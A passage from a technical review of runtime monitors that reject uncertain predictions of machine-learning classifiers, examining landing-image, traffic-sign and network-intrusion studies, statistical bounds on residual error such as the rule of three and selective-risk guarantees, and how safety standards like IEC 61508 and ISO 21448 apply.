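| Model-error | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 0.106 | 0.20 | 0.181 |
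| Operating-condition and unfamiliar-input | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 0.349 | 0.37 | 0.195 |
| Operating-condition and model-error | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 0.277 | 0.37 | 0.176 |
| Unfamiliar-input and model-error | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.273 | 0.35 | 0.180 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 0.408 | 0.48 | 0.177 |

Dario and colleagues emphasize that the three monitors together reject about half of the errors, at an Availability Cost of about 0.3. But the monitors reject 41% of all images, and random rejection at that rate would remove 41% of the errors. The error rate among accepted images falls only from 20.2% to 17.7%, and the model-error monitor alone achieves most of that improvement with a quarter of the rejections.

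The operating-condition monitor is barely better than chance because the detector works almost as well outside the specified conditions as inside them. The detector is wrong on 22% of the images the monitor rejects and on 20% of the rest. A safety engineer could still defend these rejections, because nobody designed or approved the detector for approaches outside those conditions. On that view, the Availability Cost includes answers that the aircraft was never supposed to use.

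The three monitors' separate Safety Gains add up to 0.127, and their combined gain is 0.097, or 76% of that sum. The researchers also argue that the monitors complement each other, because the two figures are close. However, three monitors that rejected images at random, independently and at the same rates, would reach about 85%, so the 76% does not show that each monitor specializes in different errors.

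### Blur, fog and noise

Dario and colleagues then corrupted the same images with five effects at three strengths each. The detector's error rate rose every time, to between 24% and 82%. The table shows four of the 15 results, with φ and the error drop calculated from the published figures.

| Corruption | ε | Unfamiliar-input monitor: φ | Error drop | Model-error monitor: φ | Error drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
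| Brightness, large | 0.605 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Fog, medium | 0.261 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Frosted blur, medium | 0.386 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Gaussian noise, medium | 0.600 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

They credit the unfamiliar-input monitor with strong Safety Gains. But in five of the 15 cases, it removed every error by rejecting every image. In six others, including all three strengths of frosted blur, it did worse than random rejection, because the share of errors it removed was slightly or clearly smaller than the share of images it rejected.

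That is partly an effect of testing each corruption separately. When every image in a test is unfamiliar, a monitor for unfamiliar inputs has little to distinguish. It is more useful when unfamiliar images are mixed with ordinary ones. If 10% of the images have medium noise, the detector makes about 242 errors per 1,000 images. The unfamiliar-input monitor catches 97 of them by rejecting 272 images, while rejecting the same number at random would catch 66. That makes the monitor almost 1.5 times as good as chance, compared with 1.06 times on ordinary images alone. If only 1% of the images are noisy, the factor is about 1.14.

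The model-error monitor has the opposite weakness. With medium noise it rejects 6% of the wrong predictions and 37% of the right ones, so the images it accepts have a higher error rate (69%) than the whole set (60%). Noise changes the values inside the detector, which are this monitor's only input. Dario and colleagues therefore recommend filtering out clearly unfamiliar images first and using the model-error monitor on the rest. They consider frequent rejections acceptable when corruptions are rare, but conclude that availability with any of these monitors is too low for a safety-critical system.

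Other studies confirm that error detection gets worse on shifted inputs. *TrustLoRA* (2025) finds that shifts in appearance make a network's wrong predictions on CIFAR-10 much harder to separate from its right ones. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) finds that the gap between the accuracy of accepted predictions and the best possible accuracy at the same coverage grows as CIFAR-10 images become more corrupted. A threshold chosen on ordinary inputs may therefore let through many more errors after a shift, both because the classifier makes more errors and because the monitor is worse at detecting them.

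### Guarantees when the inputs change

Some researchers try to guarantee a limit on the accepted error rate even when the inputs change. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) describes a method that uses labeled examples from the old conditions and unlabeled ones from the new to determine whether it can certify a threshold. The method treats the accepted error rate as infinite when coverage is zero, so a monitor can't pass by rejecting everything.

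The method assumes that the same input has the same chance of an error in both conditions, and that no kind of input becomes more than B times as common. The second assumption means that εw can grow by at most a factor of B if the threshold is unchanged. In the earlier example, the unfamiliar share doubled from 10% to 20%, so B is 2 and εw could rise from 0.0395 to at most 0.079. It rose to 0.074. If the original test had contained no unfamiliar inputs, no value of B would be large enough, and there would be no guarantee.

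*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) studies language models that choose between options while conditions change between periods. It aims to keep the accepted error rate below a limit in every period, and it can use labeled examples that arrive after each period. It updates the model only if accuracy improves on the new period without getting worse on earlier ones. An analyst who later learns which network records were attacks could realistically provide these labels, but for the first aircraft to encounter a new kind of fog, they would arrive too late.

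The best argument for novelty labels comes from theory. *Learning When to Stop* (2026), a paper on systems that learn by imitation, reviews proofs that no method that must always answer can guarantee accuracy under every possible change of inputs. A guarantee requires either assumptions about the change or permission to abstain. This justifies rejecting some correct answers, because the monitor cannot identify which answers on unfamiliar inputs are correct. It does not justify counting those rejections as successes, since the user still loses a right answer.

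### When to reject everything unfamiliar

Chow's rule offers a way to decide, because it applies to groups of inputs as well as to single ones. If a monitor can detect only that an input is unfamiliar, rejecting it does less harm on average whenever the error rate on unfamiliar inputs is higher than ρ, the harm of a rejection divided by the harm of an error. For new classes the error rate is 1, so rejection is right for any ρ below 1. For the first brightness step on CIFAR-10 the error rate is 0.196, so rejecting every brightened picture makes sense only if an error is more than about five times as bad as a rejection.

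If the monitor can also separate right from wrong answers within the unfamiliar group, it can do better than rejecting the whole group. In the landing study's medium fog images, the model-error monitor rejected 22% of the wrong predictions and 12% of the right ones, so it could still partly separate the two. In medium noise it could not, and the error rate was 60%, so rejecting every image is the better policy unless a rejection is more than 0.6 times as bad as an error.

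To settle this for a particular system, an evaluator would need correctly labelled inputs from real operation, in their real proportions, and would count the four outcomes separately for ordinary inputs, known classes that look different, and new classes. Averly and Chao report these groups separately, using a threshold that accepts 95% of the correct predictions on ordinary images. They found that no detection method was best for all the groups, and that errors on shifted images were easier to detect when the classifier was more robust. If that holds in real operation, the case for rejecting everything unfamiliar will weaken as classifiers improve, except for new classes and inputs too rare for their error rate to be measured.

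## Whether tests can establish a very small residual error probability

The Florence group wants proof that a critical component rarely fails. The obvious evidence is a low residual misclassification probability (εw) on a test set, but others doubt that an ordinary test set can prove this. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023), a study of driverless freight trains, calls plain sampling unsuitable because very small error probabilities need very large samples. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) examined software that detects cars in laser-scanner data and set limits on the error rate among its accepted detections. Neither of the two public driving datasets they used, KITTI and nuScenes, contained enough independent recordings to show that the software met any of these limits.

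Both sides use the same arithmetic but disagree about what counts as one test and how closely the tests must resemble real use.

### What an evaluator can count

Each figure is one count divided by another, and the size of the second count determines how reliable the estimate is. The rejection probability (φ) and the residual error probability (εw) are calculated over all test inputs, but the error drop is calculated only over the inputs the classifier gets wrong. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs, a test with 10,000 inputs provides about 100 errors for estimating the error drop.

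Only φ can be measured without correct labels, so an owner can track it while the system runs. Analysts who review the rejected records gradually supply the labels for φm and φc. But nobody reviews the accepted records, so εw stays unknown unless someone labels a random sample of them.

A steady φ is weak evidence that εw is steady too. In the earlier example, raising the share of unfamiliar inputs from 0% to 10% moved φ only from 0.093 to 0.103, while εw rose from 0.005 to 0.040.

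### The rule of three

If k of n independent tests end in a passed error, the estimate of εw is p = k/n, and an approximate 95% confidence interval is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If the 25 passed errors of the wrapped random forest came from exactly 1,000 tests, the interval would run from 1.5% to 3.5%. With the same error rate in 60,000 tests, it would run from 2.4% to 2.6%.

This formula fails when k is zero, because the interval then has no width. The evaluator can instead calculate the highest εw that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no passed errors. The chance of no passed errors in n independent tests is (1 − εw)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives an upper limit of about 3/n, known as the rule of three, because ln 20 ≈ 3. To show with 95% confidence that εw is below 1 in 10,000, an evaluator therefore needs about 30,000 tests without a passed error.

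Each passed error raises the number of tests required:

| Errors passed on | 95% upper bound on εw | Tests needed to show εw below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 78,000 |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 170,000 |

A good system can easily fail the shortest test. If the true εw is 1 in 20,000, twice as good as required, the chance of no passed error in 30,000 tests is only 22%. *Probabilistic Safety Regions Via Finite Families of Scalable Classifiers* (Carlevaro, Alamo and colleagues, 2023) uses a formula that, for this limit and confidence, gives a test of about 224,000 cases with 11 errors allowed. The same system would pass that test about 56% of the time, so a developer who wants to be fairly sure of passing needs a system with an error probability well below the limit.

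*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses a Bayesian estimate, (failures + 1)/(tests + 2), which assumes that all failure probabilities from 0 to 1 are equally likely before testing. After 30,000 tests without a failure, the estimate is 1 in 30,002. This is about a third of the rule-of-three limit because it is an average of the plausible values, not an upper limit. Under the same assumption, the 95% upper limit after n tests without a failure is still about 3/n.

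### Proving that a monitor catches every error

The error drop is measured only on the classifier's errors, however many correct predictions the test contains. If a monitor catches all 100 errors in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as 3%, so the result supports only an error drop of at least 97%.

In an earlier example, a system could tolerate one wrong label in every 100,000 inputs. With a classifier that was right 80% of the time, the monitor could miss at most one error in 20,000. To prove that the monitor meets this limit, an evaluator would need to see it catch 60,000 errors without missing any. The classifier makes one error in every five inputs, so the test would need 300,000 inputs. Proving that an unmonitored classifier is 99.999% accurate would also take 300,000 inputs without an error, so a monitor may make the target easier to reach, but it doesn't reduce the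 testing needed to verify it.

A developer could save work by collecting 60,000 known errors and testing the monitor on those. The test is valid only if the collected errors resemble the ones the classifier will make in use.

SPROUT's zero-error result for logistic regression on SDN20 looks strong by this standard. The dataset has 205,128 records, and Khokhar and colleagues describe a 70/30 split, so the test set probably contained about 61,500 records, of which the classifier got about 13,900 wrong. With no passed errors, εw is below about 1 in 20,500 and the error drop is above 99.98%.

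However, this was the best of 24 pairings of classifier and dataset in their chart, and the best of many results is partly due to luck. A simple correction lowers the permitted chance of being misled from 5% to 5%/24, or about 0.2%, which raises the bound on εw to about 1 in 10,000. The bound also assumes that the records are independent, which is doubtful for network traffic because one attack can produce many similar records.

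### What breaks the calculation

The first danger is choosing the threshold on the same data used to measure the errors, because the search favors thresholds that happened to let through few errors in that sample. In *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, Zhou and Wang (2026) simulated this by choosing the loosest threshold that kept the error rate among accepted examples within a limit on 200 labelled examples, then applying it to 5,000 new ones. With a limit of 5%, the error rate among accepted new examples exceeded 5% in 49% to 73% of the trials, depending on how common errors were.

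Choosing the threshold and measuring the final score on separate data avoids this. In *Improvement of Rejection for AI Safety through Loss-Based Monitoring*, Scholz, Hauer and colleagues chose the threshold for a traffic-sign classifier's monitor on part of the training data and kept the official test set for the final score.

That test set has 12,630 pictures, but they come from video sequences whose successive frames are not independent. If each sign appeared in 30 pictures, there would be only 421 signs. A test without errors would then give an upper bound of 0.7% on the share of signs the system misreads, while treating every picture as an independent test would give 0.02%.

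Patel and Jung counted their data in frames and again in whole recordings. Using frames, they found that some thresholds broke their limits in new conditions, for example when a threshold chosen in clear weather was used in rain. Using whole recordings, they could not show either that a limit was met or that it was broken.

The effective number of independent tests often lies between these extremes. It can be approximated by the standard method of dividing the number of frames by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of frames per recording and r is the correlation between errors in the same recording. With 100 recordings of 300 frames each and a correlation of only 0.1, the 30,000 frames are equivalent to about 970 independent tests.

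Wrong labels matter more as the target error probability gets smaller. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, a system that never makes a mistake will still appear to let through about 30 errors in 30,000 tests. An evaluator can recheck those 30 by hand, but it is much harder to find a wrong label that agrees with a wrong prediction, because the case looks like one of thousands of successes. Even apparent errors can be hard to settle. Patel and Jung show a detection in KITTI that was counted as wrong but may be a real object nobody labelled.

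Finally, the test must contain the same mix of inputs as real use, because a different mix changes the measured rates. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) proposes modelling how often each condition occurs in operation and drawing the tests from that model. The model's probabilities then have to be justified.

Running more tests does not make up for leaving a condition out of them. If a condition accounts for 1% of real inputs and never appears in the test, it could raise εw by as much as 0.01, which is a hundred times the limit of 1 in 10,000. To show that the limit holds separately in each of ten conditions, a developer needs about 30,000 tests without an error in each, or about 300,000 in total.

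### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

A developer who needs labelled data to choose a threshold can still obtain a valid bound by allowing for the search. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, published a procedure for this called selection with guaranteed risk. It limits the accepted error rate rather than εw, and works as follows:

1. The user sets a limit on the accepted error rate and a small probability, δ, that the guarantee may fail.
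2. The user takes m labelled examples that the classifier has not been trained on, and the software sorts them by confidence.
3. The software sets the threshold at the middle example and counts the accepted predictions and the errors among them.
4. It calculates the highest true error rate at which so few errors would still have a probability of δ/s, where s is the number of steps in the search, log₂ m rounded up.
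5. If this bound is below the limit, the software tries a looser threshold, and otherwise a stricter one. Each step halves the remaining range.
6. After s steps, it returns the last threshold and its bound.

Dividing δ by s accounts for each step being another chance to be misled. The procedure returns a threshold even if no threshold was good enough, so the user still has to compare the final bound with the limit.

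In one experiment on CIFAR-10, Geifman and El-Yaniv set a limit of 1% on the error rate for accepted pictures, with a δ of 0.001, and used 5,000 pictures to choose the threshold. The classifier answered 78% of them, with an error rate of 0.79%. On another 5,000 pictures, the error rate for accepted pictures was 0.92%. They report a guaranteed bound of 0.99%.

The classifier accepted 3,911 of the 5,000 pictures and got 31 of those wrong. With the stated δ and 13 search steps, the paper's formula gives a bound of about 1.5%, not the reported 0.99%. If the true error rate were 0.99%, a result this good would occur about 12% of the time, not 0.1%. The paper's best-known result is a guaranteed error rate of 2% on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, where an answer counts as right if the true class is among the classifier's five best guesses. The same check gives a bound of about 2.3% for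 that result. The procedure is sound, but these published thresholds are too loose to support the stated guarantee.

The number of tests needed also depends on the formula used for the bound. Geifman and El-Yaniv use the exact binomial probability, while some other methods use Hoeffding's inequality, which is simpler but much looser. Zhou and Wang calculate that, with 200 examples, a δ of 0.1 and a limit of 5%, the exact formula requires 149 accepted predictions without an error, and Hoeffding's requires 1,520. The gap grows as the limit shrinks. For a single fixed threshold and a limit of 1 in 10,000, Hoeffding's inequality would require about 150 million tests, compared with 30,000 for the exact formula.

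### Later methods and what they assume

Researchers have since extended this approach to other kinds of error. Many newer methods limit the average "loss", which measures how bad each output is.

| Method | What it limits | When the guarantee holds | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection with guaranteed risk | Accepted error rate | With probability at least 1 − δ | Independent examples from the conditions of use |
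| Risk-controlling prediction sets | Average loss | With probability at least 1 − δ | The same, and a loss that moves in only one direction as the threshold changes |
| Learn then Test | Average of any loss between 0 and 1 | With probability at least 1 − δ | Independent examples, with the candidate thresholds fixed beforehand |
| Conformal risk control | Average loss | On average over many calibration samples | Exchangeable examples, and a loss that moves in only one direction |

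Examples are exchangeable if their order carries no information, so a new input could just as well have been one of the labelled ones. This assumption is slightly weaker than independence, but it still rules out a change in conditions.

Conformal risk control can limit εw directly, because loosening the threshold can never lower εw. The accepted error rate can rise and fall, as it did in the example with ten predictions, so it needs a different method. For εw, the condition is:

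(errors passed on + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ limit

For a limit of 1 in 10,000, 9,999 tests are enough if the monitor passes no errors, about a third of the number the rule of three requires. Fewer tests are needed because the limit only has to hold on average over many repetitions of the whole calibration. The error probability at the one threshold a developer installs may exceed it.

*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) adds a second threshold. The first determines which inputs to accept, and the second determines how many possible labels to return for each. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) aims for a joint guarantee on the accepted error rate and the coverage.

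None of the guarantees in the table holds if the inputs change arbitrarily. Zhou and Wang simulated six groups of inputs with different error rates and chose thresholds with the exact bound, which allowed the error rate to exceed its limit in 10% of trials. When they mixed all six groups in both calibration and testing, the error rate exceeded the limit in at most 1% of trials. When they calibrated on three groups and tested on the other three, this rose to between 11% and 30%. Using the strictest threshold from any of the calibration groups reduced it to 7% or less, but with an error limit of 10%, coverage fell from 62% to 2%.

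### What safety standards ask for

IEC 61508, the general international standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, has four safety integrity levels. For a protective function that rarely has to act, the average probability of failure on demand must be below 1 in 10 at the lowest level and below 1 in 10,000 at the highest. By the rule of three, these limits correspond to 30 and 30,000 demands without a dangerous failure.

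A demand in those figures is an occasion when the whole function has to act, not a single picture. A road camera works continuously, and the standard limits dangerous failures per hour for continuous functions. Even the lowest level requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. Showing this by testing would take 300,000 hours, or about 34 years, of driving without a dangerous failure. At ten pictures per second, that is nearly 11 billion pictures. The standard also sets requirements for how developers design and check the system, so a long test would not be enough by itself.

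Developers can reduce the testing needed by breaking the requirement into parts. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) starts from the requirement that software on a taxiing aircraft fails to confirm a certain sign in fewer than 2 in 10,000 taxi operations. Direct proof would take 15,000 operations without a failure. Instead, the paper derives a limit on the chance of missing the sign in one image. Suppose the software takes ten images and needs to recognize the sign in at least three. If the misses were independent, it could miss the sign in about 22% of images and still meet the requirement. A few hundred images could establish that rate, but misses in successive images are unlikely to be independent, as with the car approaching a stopped one.

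In 2022, Scholz and colleagues considered no existing standard suitable for assessing neural networks in cars. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, followed in 2024. According to Patel and Jung, the specification requires developers to identify cases in which an AI system meets its safety requirements for only part of its possible inputs, and to report them to the team developing the larger system. Developers cannot identify such a case from an overall εw, because it averages over all inputs.

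The related standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as when a sensor performs badly in rain. It requires developers to evaluate how the system responds to conditions that could trigger a hazard. But Patel and Jung note that the standard's example of a statistical argument assumes a single environment and doesn't explain what holds in another. They therefore propose testing each condition separately and concluding that the target is met, that it is not met, or that the data are insufficient to decide. They also report the share of correct detections that each successful threshold accepts.

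### Error drop and diagnostic coverage

IEC 61508 also defines diagnostic coverage, which closely resembles the error drop. It is the share of dangerous failures that automatic checks detect while the equipment is running. The standard treats coverage of at least 60% as low, 90% as medium and 99% as high. By these thresholds alone, the wrapper on the random forest, which removes 80% of the errors, would count as low coverage, and SPROUT's result on SDN20 would count as high.

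Diagnostic coverage and the error drop are only partly comparable. Diagnostic coverage counts only dangerous failures, whereas the error drop counts every misclassification, harmless or not. Engineers also usually estimate diagnostic coverage from a list of the ways a component can fail and how often each occurs, and nobody has such a list for a neural network's mistakes. Finally, the monitor has to catch a wrong label before the system acts on it, and the label may last for only one input. A check for a broken sensor may still be in time a few seconds later, because the sensor typically stays broken until someone repairs it.

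To claim with 95% confidence that a monitor catches at least 99% of dangerous errors, an evaluator would need to test it on about 300 such errors, and it would have to catch them all. The driving study by Salvi and colleagues had only 13 hazardous misses for most of its monitors. Catching all 13 would have established, at the same confidence level, only that a monitor catches at least 79%.
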